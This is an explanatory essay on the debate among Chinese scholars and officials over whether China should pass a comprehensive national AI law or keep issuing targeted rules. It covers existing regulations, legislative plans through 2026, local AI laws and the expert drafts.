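# Should China Pass a Comprehensive AI Law? The Debate among Chinese Legal Scholars and Officials

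## China's existing AI rules and the plans for a national law

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence. It governs the technology through general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and through narrower rules that government agencies have issued since 2022. Chinese legal scholars and officials disagree about whether to add a comprehensive national law that covers AI across sectors. Some want one soon, while others would keep passing short rules, each aimed at one problem, and leave a general law for later. Several groups of academics have written full drafts, which have no legal force. On 3 November 2026 the government said it would speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. China still had no such law at that point, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the news outlet Caixin (财新).

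### Who makes which rules

Chinese national rules have three main ranks. Statutes rank highest. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, meets in full only once a year, so its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank second. Below these are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue alone or jointly. The most important of these agencies for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

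Under the Legislation Law, which governs how laws are made, departmental rules may only carry out what a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order already provides for. Without such a basis, an agency may not use a rule to reduce the rights of citizens or companies, add to their duties, expand its own powers or reduce its own responsibilities. Where no statute or administrative regulation covers the conduct, the State Council generally lets agencies set fines of at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000). Only statutes may govern certain subjects, including crimes and the basic institutions of civil law. The internet regulator can therefore order a chatbot company to label its output if a law such as the Cybersecurity Law provides a basis, but it cannot create a new crime or change the law on who pays when an AI system causes harm.

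Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, favours targeted rules over a general law for now. Yet in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview in Legal Daily (法治日报), he proposed raising the systems for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment above the rank of departmental rules in due course, to give them more authority and effect.

### The rules in force

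The Civil Code and the Criminal Law are general laws that also apply to AI. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law are more directly relevant. The State Council, whose administrative regulations rank below these statutes, has made none devoted to AI, so almost all the specific duties come from agencies. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) for the law firm Han Kun, lists the main ones. In the table, "filing" means registering an algorithm or model with the authorities, in some cases after a safety assessment.

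| In force | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithm recommendation | Filing for algorithms that can shape opinion or mobilise people; no unreasonable price differences based on a user's habits; an option to switch off personalised recommendations |
| January 2023 | Deep synthesis (face swaps, synthetic voices and similar) | Labels where the public could be confused; separate consent before editing a person's face or voice |
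| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Safety assessment and filing for services that can shape opinion; records of where training data came from |
| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | A visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata; checks by platforms |
| March 2026 | Ethics review of AI research and development | Ethics committees; a further expert review for three high-risk kinds of work |
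| July 2026 | Human-like interactive services, such as AI companions | Safety assessment at launch and at one million registered or 100,000 monthly users; no virtual intimate relationships for minors; intervention when a user threatens self-harm |

In April 2026 regulators also published a draft of a seventh set of rules, on "digital humans" such as virtual presenters. Most of these rules cover a particular technique or type of product, and one product can easily fall under several. A companion app with a synthetic voice, for example, probably has to comply with at least four.

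China has also begun to address AI in its statutes. In October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhi described the new provisions to 法治日报 as a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. That seems generous, because the article places no duty on any company and carries no penalty of its own, although an agency could cite it when writing a new rule.

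The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law is stricter. *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (张 and 彭, 2026) reports that the State Council sent it to the Standing Committee in August 2026. Under the draft, a self-driving car would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and its owner would have to register it, before it could use public roads. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the car's traffic violations. Lawmakers are settling a hard question about responsibility for an AI system through an existing statute, without an AI law.

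### How a "small, fast, flexible" rule works

Chinese officials call short, narrow, quickly passed rules "small, fast, flexible" (小快灵), both in AI and well beyond it. 冀 (2026), in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, reports a press conference at which Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, applied the term to regulations on supplying cruise ships in port and on foreign-related intellectual property disputes. Those are administrative regulations, so the term describes a way of legislating and is not limited to the lowest-ranking rules. In AI, though, agencies have made nearly all such rules, and the usual example is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services.

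OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which prompted the Cyberspace Administration to write rules on generative AI. It published draft rules with 21 articles on 11 April 2023 and gave the public a month to comment. Seven agencies issued the final text, with 24 articles, on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, the Personal Information Protection Law took ten months from first reading to passage alone.

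The text changed considerably in those three months, mostly in the companies' favour. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, while the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version still requires them to correct the model but sets no deadline. It also removes a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Penalties now come from the higher statutes, and where those specify none, the agencies can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. The final text also expressly exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

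A company that does offer such a service has duties at each stage. It must use lawfully sourced training data and respect intellectual property. 解 and colleagues advise keeping a ledger of each source's origin and ownership. If the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots, the company must carry out a safety assessment and complete a filing. Once the service is running, the company must deal promptly with illegal output and adjust the model through further training.

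The measures, still labelled "interim" after more than three years, do not specify what counts as passing the assessment. The national cybersecurity standards committee did so in a technical document in February 2024. It called for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers were acceptable. A national standard followed in November 2025. Much of the flexibility of the Chinese approach comes from this arrangement, because officials can tighten or loosen a standard without changing the rule above it. The drawback is that much of what binds a company is in documents that rank far below a statute.

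### The official plans, 2023 to 2026

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish a yearly legislative work plan listing the bills they intend to work on. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both included a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. This made the law a preparatory item, meaning a project for research and drafting with no fixed date for deliberation. The law was never close to being passed, although foreign readers sometimes took the entry as a sign that it was.

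The 2025 legislative plans no longer named an AI law. The State Council referred only to advancing legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress kept the subject among its preparatory items under the same label. That wording could cover one statute, several, or amendments to existing ones.

Official statements became more supportive of AI legislation during 2026. In March, the Standing Committee's annual report promised more research on AI legislation, and the justice minister, He Rong, said her ministry would speed up such research. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee and the State Council released their plans for the year on 11 May. The State Council promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of artificial intelligence".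 In the same passage, which MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarises in English, it also promised faster work on separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply-chain security and major uses of AI.

The legislature was more reserved. The Standing Committee's own plan (全国人大常委会 2026) lists 15 bills for continued deliberation and 19 for a first reading. AI is in neither group. It comes at the end of the preparatory items, in a phrase about "legislative projects" in areas that also include taxation and online abuse. The bodies concerned are to "promptly carry out research and drafting", with deliberation "as circumstances permit" (视情安排审议). Other preparatory items, such as a telecommunications law and a consumption tax law, are listed by name. The difference between the two plans matters because,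 however quickly the State Council drafts a bill, the Standing Committee's leadership decides when it goes on the agenda.

Two statements by the National Development and Reform Commission, the State Council's economic planning agency, went further. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to "speed up the legislative process for the AI law" (张 and 刘, 2026, *超30%增速 人工智能成为经济增长的澎湃动力源*). His statement used a name for the law that had dropped out of the plans. 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports that Jiang tied the law to a "dynamic balance" between development and safety. He also hoped for an approach to AI governance with Chinese characteristics, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

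On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, gave the fullest official description so far, which *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026) reports at length. He said the government would review China's experience of governing AI and "accelerate basic, comprehensive AI legislation" (基础性综合性立法), which would form the "four beams and eight pillars" of the legal system for AI, a stock phrase for a load-bearing frame. It would also speed up separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses. Because AI changes quickly, officials would evaluate the rules periodically and adjust outdated ones. Wang also spoke of regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision, and of getting companies to disclose safety risks and report incidents. He did not say whether the law would include either measure.

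Neither statement gave a date. The Standing Committee closed its session three days after Wang spoke, without adopting an AI law. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and ratified the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization. By early December 2026 the government had published no draft of an AI law, and the project was still formally a preparatory item.

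### Whether, when and what kind

People who argue about "the AI law" are often arguing about different questions: whether China should have a comprehensive law, when it should pass one, and what the law would be for.

Chinese scholars and officials disagree less about whether to pass a national AI law than the heated debate suggests. *外媒关注中国高质量立法,今年将加强重点领域、新兴领域、涉外领域立法* (陈, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), a report from the 2026 NPC session, includes remarks by Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy and head of the Sichuan lawyers' association, who wants a higher-level law because he finds the present rules fragmented. Zhi Zhenfeng differs on timing, and told 法治日报 that China should legislate field by field first and then pass a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. He Jie, a member of the national political advisory body, takes a similar position, suggesting that local governments legislate first. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路*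 (2026) likewise presents local AI laws as exploratory steps toward later rules.

The law's purpose is the least settled of the three. A law that mainly promotes AI would put duties on the state, such as funding research or opening up data and computing power. China already has promotion laws, such as the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025. A mainly regulatory law would put duties on developers and providers and back them with penalties. A coordinating law would set out which agency decides what, and by what procedure, and leave most of the substance to other rules. A real statute would mix all of these, but the proportions matter a great deal, because someone who fears that a law would burden companies has little reason to oppose one that mostly funds computing centres. The official phrase "healthy development" does not indicate which kind of law to choose.

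A "comprehensive" law could mean one that tries to cover everything, or one that applies across all sectors without settling every question in each of them. Zhi warns that the first kind may end up as empty principles, which is a fair objection. In the same interview, Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University Law School, described a much more limited law of the second kind. It would name the values and interests that everyone in the industry must take into account, then allocate decision-making powers and set procedures for each kind of issue. The State Council's plan and Wang's statement fit Dai's description better, since both include separate rules for data, algorithms and particular uses alongside the comprehensive law.

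It is not quite certain whether the future text will be a statute or an administrative regulation. "Legislation" (立法) in Chinese official usage covers both, and Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Chen and colleagues in March 2026 that the level and form of AI legislation still needed study. Jiang's term "AI law" in July suggests a statute, but Wang's wording in November would also fit a regulation that the State Council could pass alone.

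## The argument for targeted rules first

By 2024 most academics wanted faster work on an AI law, according to the editors' introduction to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), a discussion among eight experts in a Chinese journal. Senior staff of the legislature and some prominent researchers were more hesitant. Their case for passing targeted rules first has four independent premises: AI changes too fast for a statute, its uses vary too much for a single law, existing law can handle most problems, and imposing duties early would slow China's growth and weaken its competitive position.

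### A statute would go out of date

In Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), an interview with the magazine Southern People Weekly, Yao Xu, a governance researcher at the Shanghai university, argues that a hurried AI law may fall behind the technology and achieve little. With most new things, he says, people need perhaps ten years to see the wider consequences. By then they understand the problems, and even a law with real force meets little resistance, but AI moves too fast for this. Yao would rather keep revising the existing rules, "moving fast in small steps". For example, he thinks it is worth discussing whether the filing system for generative AI, which companies have already put nearly 800 models through, needs reform.

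Chen Jidong put the same worry, as a question, in the title of a journal article, *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* (2026).

China's labelling rules, which regulators extended from deep synthesis to AI-generated content generally, show how revision in small steps can work. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, praises this approach in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), but she also calls it part of a transition toward a comprehensive, higher-level legal framework.

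One could reply to Yao that a statute need not contain the parts that change. China already leaves the pass mark for a chatbot's safety test to technical standards, and could continue to do so under an AI law. *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024), a journal article on the basic path for AI legislation, proposes a law of abstract rights and duties that regulators would adjust through sandboxes and delegated legislation. Zhang's own earlier article, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), favoured a law that lawmakers would model on the general part of a code and improve in stages.

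Targeted rules also become outdated. An agency can revise them quickly but may not do so, and the system Yao cites is nearly three years old. AI's rapid development is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a much weaker reason not to pass one.

### One law would be too vague

Zhi Zhenfeng fears that a general law would end in empty principles because AI products have so little in common. He told Legal Daily that industries differ widely, so lawmakers can fit rules to them more precisely field by field. A self-driving car needs rules about road tests and accidents, while a companion chatbot needs rules about children and emotional dependence. A rule broad enough to cover both, such as "providers shall ensure safety", would not specify what either company must do.

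Sun Xiaoxia makes a related complaint in *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026). He argues that people who want early, strict and across-the-board regulation treat AI as uniform and its risks as simultaneous. They overlook differences in stage of development, capability and use, and anxiety drives the regulation. Sun traces many of the risks to a mismatch between a system's abilities (能) and its intelligence (智), and wants the law to match both to the task. But he assumes that China will draft a law, and his advice is about how to write it.

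Regulating AI field by field is difficult because general-purpose models are used across fields. Zhang points out that generative AI can produce text, images and code for many purposes, so its risks may appear in unexpected places. Separate laws for medicine, finance and education would each have to cover the same underlying model or rely on another law to do so. Wang Yi (2026) writes in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that China's scattered rules already contain both gaps and duplicate regulation.

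Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, suggest a law with a general part and specific parts, which would answer much of Zhi's objection. In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), law professor Liu Yanhong thinks a unified law does not suit the speed of AI and scattered laws cannot deal with its risks systematically. She so proposes a "coordinated" model, but leaves most of its design open.

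### Existing law can do most of the work

The most authoritative advocate of this premise is Wang Hongyu, who directs the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the NPC Standing Committee's professional staff body. He presented his views at an internet law conference in Beijing on 11 July 2024. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argued that an official in his position needs the commission's approval for such a speech and in effect speaks for it. MLex's *Top Chinese legislative official calls for cautious, phased approach to AI law* (2024) also covered the speech.

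Wang wanted lawmakers and courts to start with existing law and extend it through interpretation. The Supreme People's Court can issue judicial interpretations, which are general instructions on how courts should apply a statute, without waiting for a case. Wang's example of a question for interpretation was whether a company that trains a language model on copyrighted works can rely on fair use. He suggested that local governments or the State Council legislate for specific applications, as local governments had done for connected cars. He proposed "small, fast, flexible" laws or amendments for urgent problems, and thought serious abuse might call for changes to the criminal law. He still saw a place for a general AI law, but wanted to limit it to questions common to the whole field.

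Chinese authorities can already punish some AI companies without an AI law. Procuratorate Daily reports that in September 2025 police found that a firm selling training-data services had processed facial data without the required assessment of the effect on personal information. They penalised the firm and ordered it to correct the problem. Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, would like lawmakers to do as much as possible within the existing branches of law, by identifying a problem, revising the relevant provision, watching how it works in practice and revising it again.

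There has been less progress on Wang's copyright example. More than two years after his speech, the lawyer Zeng Lin told the same newspaper that the Copyright Law still had no provision on AI training. The 2023 measures prohibit providers from infringing intellectual property, but they are only departmental rules. A court can use them to assess how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct basis for deciding who owns a right or who has infringed it. Zeng looks to an amended Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases for a solution, and these are roughly the tools Wang recommended. Wang was probably right about what those tools can do. It is unclear whether they will be used in time, although an AI law that did not address copyright would be no quicker.

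### Early duties would slow China down

Wang accepted that the early development of AI carries risks but saw no need to exaggerate them. He argued that too much concern for safety could lead to stagnation and the loss of China's competitive advantage. He summed this up in the phrase "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展就是最大的不安全).

He also drew a lesson from how Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 affected the British car industry. The act limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not lift these restrictions for light vehicles until 1896. The example does not really support targeted rules, because the Red Flag Act was itself a narrow rule about one technology. It went wrong because its duties were strict and Parliament took three decades to remove them, which could happen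 to a rule of any breadth.

There is some evidence beyond the analogy. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) reports that industry leaders cited American restrictions on advanced AI chips and China's technological gap with its US rivals, and argued that existing statutes and rules were enough. The restrictions and the gap show that China has a lot to lose from a mistake, but not how much a law would slow its companies down. Companies also have an obvious interest in arguing against a law.

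Regulators softened the generative AI measures in 2023, which is more direct evidence, at least of what they believed. Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the change as an abrupt turn toward innovation, and MLex's analysts thought the original duties could have overburdened companies. Chinese AI has grown quickly under the softer text, so perhaps the softening helped. The growth could equally show that a binding duty did little harm, since the nearly 800 models Yao mentions all went through a compulsory filing.

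The main reply to this premise comes from Yao himself, who says regulation can promote innovation because clear boundaries and entry requirements reduce uncertainty. Some companies seem to agree. In Legal Daily's *多地加速推进自动驾驶专项立法* (2026), Feng Xingya, chairman of the carmaker GAC, wants the law to recognise the machine as the driver and make the manufacturer fully responsible for the product's reliability once a car drives itself. Zhu Huarong, chairman of China Changan Automobile, wants rules that settle responsibility for each level of automation. A company might ask for liability because uncertainty about liability costs it more, or because a strict rule would hurt its smaller rivals. Either way, these large manufacturers are asking for binding national rules, but the rules they want are for self-driving cars, so their example supports clear statutes more than a comprehensive AI law.

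In 2026, Wang built on his speech in an article for the journal Studies on Intelligent Society. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported that the article introduced new priorities while continuing his earlier thinking. The report also described risks as mounting, in contrast to the 2024 warning against exaggerating them.

Government policy has since moved beyond the series of steps that Wang described in 2024. Caixin reported in November 2026 that the government plans to work on a comprehensive law and narrower rules at the same time.

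### The Collingridge dilemma

Several of the experts who spoke to Procuratorate Daily brought up the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has spread through the economy and is difficult and expensive to change.

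Supporters of targeted rules can argue that if regulators cannot foresee the effects of AI, they should make small commitments that they can reverse. Collingridge himself favoured decisions that are easy to correct. Supporters of an early law can argue that AI becomes harder to control as more people use it. Generative AI already had more than 600 million registered users in China by March 2025, according to Lü Hongbing, a member of the national political advisory body, in Global Times' *It’s imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025). At that scale, the period when AI is easy to control may be nearly over.

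The dilemma also challenges Yao's ten-year picture, in which a law meets little resistance once people understand a technology well. Collingridge's argument suggests that resistance would be strong by then, because companies and users would have built their habits and investments around the technology.

None of this determines the form of the law, since lawmakers could make a comprehensive statute easy to amend, and twenty small rules could together be very hard to undo. Li Shiliang, the head of the Sichuan lawyers' association, concludes from the same dilemma that China should keep gathering experience and move steadily, but he thinks a comprehensive law is necessary in the long run.

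### When the time would be ripe

Zhi has said that lawmakers would need to understand the inherent patterns of AI's development before they write a national law. They would also need to know AI's uses and the industry well enough to decide what to regulate and how strictly, and to have a firm grasp of the existing rules and how regulators apply them.

These conditions mean that he wants a comprehensive law to come later, but he doesn't say how to tell when any of them has been met. The last is probably closest to being met, because Chinese regulators have several years of experience with filings and assessments. The first is much harder to meet. If AI keeps changing as fast as people like Yao say, lawmakers may never feel that they have grasped its patterns, and the condition could postpone a law indefinitely. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include rules on training data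 and on the responsibilities of developers, providers and users, which are also among the subjects that supporters of a comprehensive law most want it to settle.

In March 2025 Lü Hongbing proposed an intermediate step, a State Council regulation on generative AI alone, made by the "small, fast, flexible" method while research on wider legislation continued. It would rank above the current departmental rules and set out the rights and duties of developers, service providers, users and regulators. Developers would have to filter and classify their training data and remove inappropriate content from existing models, retraining them if necessary. He wants the regulation to centre on "socialist core values".

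Lü also opposes requiring permission for every dataset and would instead have developers pay royalties when they use protected works commercially. This is a sensible compromise, but a State Council regulation probably cannot make this change by itself, because it would alter rights that the Copyright Law grants. The regulation would also leave out AI that does not generate content, including much of the AI that drives cars. The proposal is an attractive way to give the 2023 measures more authority, but it would not replace a general law.

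### Local laws as experiments

Zhi expects court cases and local laws to give the national legislature examples to learn from. Wang's speech also relied on local legislation. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, before large language models had reached the public. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told 瞭望 that the aim then was to help the industry establish itself. Both laws nevertheless sorted AI by risk. High-risk uses needed an assessment beforehand, while medium- and low-risk uses needed only disclosure beforehand and control afterwards.

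A second wave arrived in 2026. 瞭望 and Legal Daily's *破解产业痛点促进技术向善* (2026) describe its main provisions. The table gives the position in early November.

| Place | Stage | What the text tries |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | Passed | Sandboxes, and "triggered" supervision |
| Guangzhou | Passed | A coordinating role for the city government, with set tasks for departments and advice from think tanks |
| Jiangsu | Draft, first reading in July | A duty to explain algorithmic decisions, on request, in areas such as health care, finance and justice |
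| Xiamen | Draft, second reading in October | AI specialists on site to help plan projects and give technical advice |
| Nanjing | Draft | Limited trials of technologies with uncertain risks; monitoring of effects on jobs |
| Hangzhou | Draft | Measures against abusive layoffs in the name of AI; traceable records when officials use algorithms in decisions; a chapter on open source |

Some of these ideas are new, and the Jiangsu duty to explain would let people demand an explanation. The laws work as experiments only if someone learns from the results. Shenzhen offers the best example of such learning. Its law required the government to publish lists of possible uses for AI. When the city's legislature later inspected how the law was working, it found that officials were sometimes keener to publish uses than to put them into practice. The city took up the legislature's recommendations in later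 policies.

The wider set of local laws provides weaker evidence. Much of the 2026 wave repeats national requirements on filing, labelling and ethics review, and the drafts resemble one another. Wen sees this similarity as a sign of consensus and may be right, but similar laws make poor experiments because there is little to compare. Industrial growth can't measure their success either, because the places that pass these laws already have strong AI industries. Revenue in Hangzhou's core AI industry rose 23.1 per cent in 2025, before the city had an AI law.

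Self-driving cars provide a longer test. Shenzhen passed China's first local law on connected vehicles in June 2022, and many other places followed. Some drew on local knowledge, such as Chongqing's law, which has been in force since 1 November 2026 and requires companies to test their cars for the mountain city's steep slopes, sharp bends, tunnels and fog. But the laws define connected vehicles differently. Chongqing includes cars with driver assistance, while Tianjin includes only cars with at least conditional automation. Fu Zitang, a law professor and NPC deputy, complains that such laws have limited rank and reach, and wants a national statute so that self-driving cars can operate across regions. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law reached the Standing Committee in August 2026, a little over four years after Shenzhen passed its law. The sequence that Wang described can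 therefore lead to national legislation, though slowly, and in this case it led to a draft revision of an existing law rather than an AI law.

Local experiments can teach lawmakers very little about the largest questions. The experts and local drafters who spoke to 瞭望 said that China still needs national law on who is responsible for AI, on citizens' rights, on governance across regions and on international rules. A city cannot change the civil law on who pays for harm, and its rules apply only within its boundary, even though people elsewhere can use the same chatbot. If Jiangsu passes its draft, a patient there could demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but a patient in neighbouring Anhui would have no such right under that law, even if both hospitals used the same model.

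## The argument for a single comprehensive law

Neither national agencies nor cities can change the civil law on who pays for harm, and much of the case for a comprehensive law starts from that limit. On 24 December 2025, Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of the China University of Political Science and Law, called in Legal Daily for progress on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. His article revived the debate, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).

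Other advocates have drafted the law themselves. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the team behind the Model Law, whose first version is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang Linghan, Shi's colleague, is listed first among the seven drafters of the "scholars' draft" of March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Dai Xin of Peking University wants a thinner law that would mainly settle who decides each kind of issue and by what procedure.

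These scholars object that the present rules have low legal rank, agencies' roles overlap, companies face uncertainty, state support has no legal basis, and China has no single text to show other countries. Their opponents reply that narrower amendments could fix these problems, and they could fix some of them.

### Rules that rank too low

Zhou Hui argued in a 2024 journal discussion that the existing rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits both their scope and the tools available to regulators. The rules on AI companions are an example. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei, lawyers at Han Kun, wrote in January 2026 that without an AI statute, the internet regulator had to base its draft on other laws. The draft cited eight laws and regulations, from the Civil Code to a regulation protecting minors online, none of which was written to address emotional dependence on chatbots.

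A rule's legal rank matters most for liability, copyright and citizens' rights, because these concern what private parties owe each other. An agency's rule cannot give an injured user a new claim for damages or take away an author's right to refuse permission to use a work.

Narrower changes could deal with all three. The legislature could add an article on AI to the Civil Code. It might not need to act on copyright, because the Copyright Law lets administrative regulations add to its list of free permitted uses, so the State Council could probably create an exception for AI training. Lü Hongbing's royalty scheme would be harder to introduce this way, since it would be a compulsory licence. Courts have also begun to address these issues. King & Wood Mallesons' *人工智能的法律探究* (2024) notes that the internet courts in Beijing and Guangzhou had already ruled on copyright in AI-generated work and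 on infringement by a generative AI provider.

The Personal Information Protection Law already lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them, and refuse decisions that a machine makes alone. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, wrote in 2023 in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum on the Model Law, that to his knowledge nobody had enforced the existing law's provisions on automated decisions. Giving AI rules the higher rank of a statute won't by itself do much for citizens if statutory rights can go unenforced.

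The remaining argument for a single law is mostly about consistency. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, observed that the 2023 generative AI measures use the term "service providers" for both companies that build models and companies that sell services on top of them. Separate amendments to the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the privacy law would each have to distinguish the two, preferably in the same way, and each would need its own slot on the legislature's agenda. A single law would be tidier and perhaps quicker, but it is not needed to give the rules the rank of law.

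### Nine dragons

Chinese critics call the overlap between agencies "nine dragons governing the water" (九龙治水), meaning that several regulators claim authority over the same subject. Seven agencies issued the generative AI measures, and the number of rules keeps growing. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists AI agents among the subjects of rules that China introduced or put into effect in 2026.

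Cheng Ying is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. In the journal discussion, she said companies commonly told researchers that they could not work out how the assessment of a large model relates to the ethics review, because the two partly overlap. She wants an AI law to establish a unified assessment and specify which agency is responsible.

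China has tried to solve this problem by statute before. Mingli Shi recalled in the DigiChina forum that scholars had wanted a new agency for personal data, but that the Personal Information Protection Law authorised the Cyberspace Administration to coordinate other regulators. Supervision remained split between the Cyberspace Administration, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and various sector regulators. She concluded that a new AI office would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and that lawmakers would have to limit the powers of existing agencies.

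The State Council could do part of this without an AI law. It supervises the agencies that run the two assessments, so it could tell them to merge the paperwork. China also created its National Data Administration in 2023 through a government reorganisation, without first passing a statute. But an office created this way cannot take over powers that a statute gives to another agency. Transferring those powers would require amending several laws or passing one that overrides them, so coordination is a better reason for a comprehensive law than rank.

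This is also the defect that Dai's thin law is best suited to fix. Chen asked in the same forum which harms from AI existing laws cannot address, because without an answer nobody can set the limits of a new regulator's power. A law built around who decides what would force legislators to answer. A long law could still avoid the question, and the scholars' draft more or less does. It leaves AI to the existing departments, each in its own field, and adds a national coordination mechanism above them.

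### Expectations that last

Wang Yi, also of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, sees law as a way to build trust, because defining rights, duties and remedies gives people stable expectations about a technology whose workings they cannot see. Wang Jun, one of the drafters of the Model Law, said that consumers' distrust limits how far the industry can grow, and that clear duties can greatly improve the business environment.

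A company needs to know what a rule requires and whether it will last. Statutes tend to last, and the Cybersecurity Law was in force for more than eight years before the legislature first amended it. The main rules on generative AI, by contrast, are still labeled "interim".

The expert drafts would leave companies with much of their present uncertainty about what the rules require. The Model Law relies on a "negative list" of products and services that need a permit, but the regulator would write the list later and revise it periodically. Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi both noted that the approach's success would depend on what the list contains, for which the draft gives few criteria. The scholars' draft puts extra duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models (large models that other companies adapt for many purposes) above "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use.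 The draft gives no figure for that level and requires regulators to adjust the tiers "dynamically", so a company just below the level would still have little idea whether the extra duties would apply to it the following year.

This flexibility is sensible for the reasons Yao Xu gives about the speed of AI, but it weakens the claim that a statute brings certainty. Opponents have the stronger argument here, because making the interim measures permanent, or turning them into a State Council regulation, would give companies much of the same stability.

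### State support, and why advocates want a law that promotes AI

Eighteen of the 96 articles in the scholars' draft are about development and promotion. They come between the chapter of general principles and the detailed duties on companies. The state would build public computing platforms and give small firms access to them, open up government data, fund basic research and offer tax credits. The Model Law has a similar chapter.

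Most of this does not need an AI law. China already supports the industry, and the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law covers much of the same material. The draft offers tax credits only "in accordance with legal provisions", so companies would still have to rely on tax law for them. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University concede in the journal discussion that the law on scientific and technological progress already covers the commercial use of research and cooperation between companies and universities. They argue that different fields need their own rules, which supporters of targeted legislation also believe.

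Government support for AI does need a statutory basis when it takes something from someone else. Under the scholars' draft, the authorities could appoint another company to take over a computing centre if its operator can no longer run it. The draft also limits copyright to make more training data available, which an agency cannot do, whatever its budget. Cheng reported that Chinese developers train large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Domestic datasets draw mainly on local government portals and major news sites, and copyright largely keeps out commercial data and academic databases such as CNKI.

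This helps to explain why several advocates want a law that mainly promotes AI. Zhang Linghan uses the slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity, which she traces to a 2023 meeting between Premier Li Qiang and German business leaders. Wang Hongyu took the same slogan as a reason to go slowly with a general law. Zhang, however, calls China a "leading chaser" (领先的追赶者), a country near the front but still catching up, and concludes that it needs a law that lightens the duties of AI providers. Her draft exempts scientific research and free open-source AI, reserves the heaviest duties for critical AI, and allows lighter penalties for companies with a working compliance system.

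Chinese regulators have already required filings, labels and safety assessments through departmental rules, which rank below statutes. But they could not use such rules to excuse a company from criminal punishment or from compensating someone it has harmed. Advocates of lighter treatment for AI companies therefore have a stronger reason to want a statute than advocates of stricter treatment.

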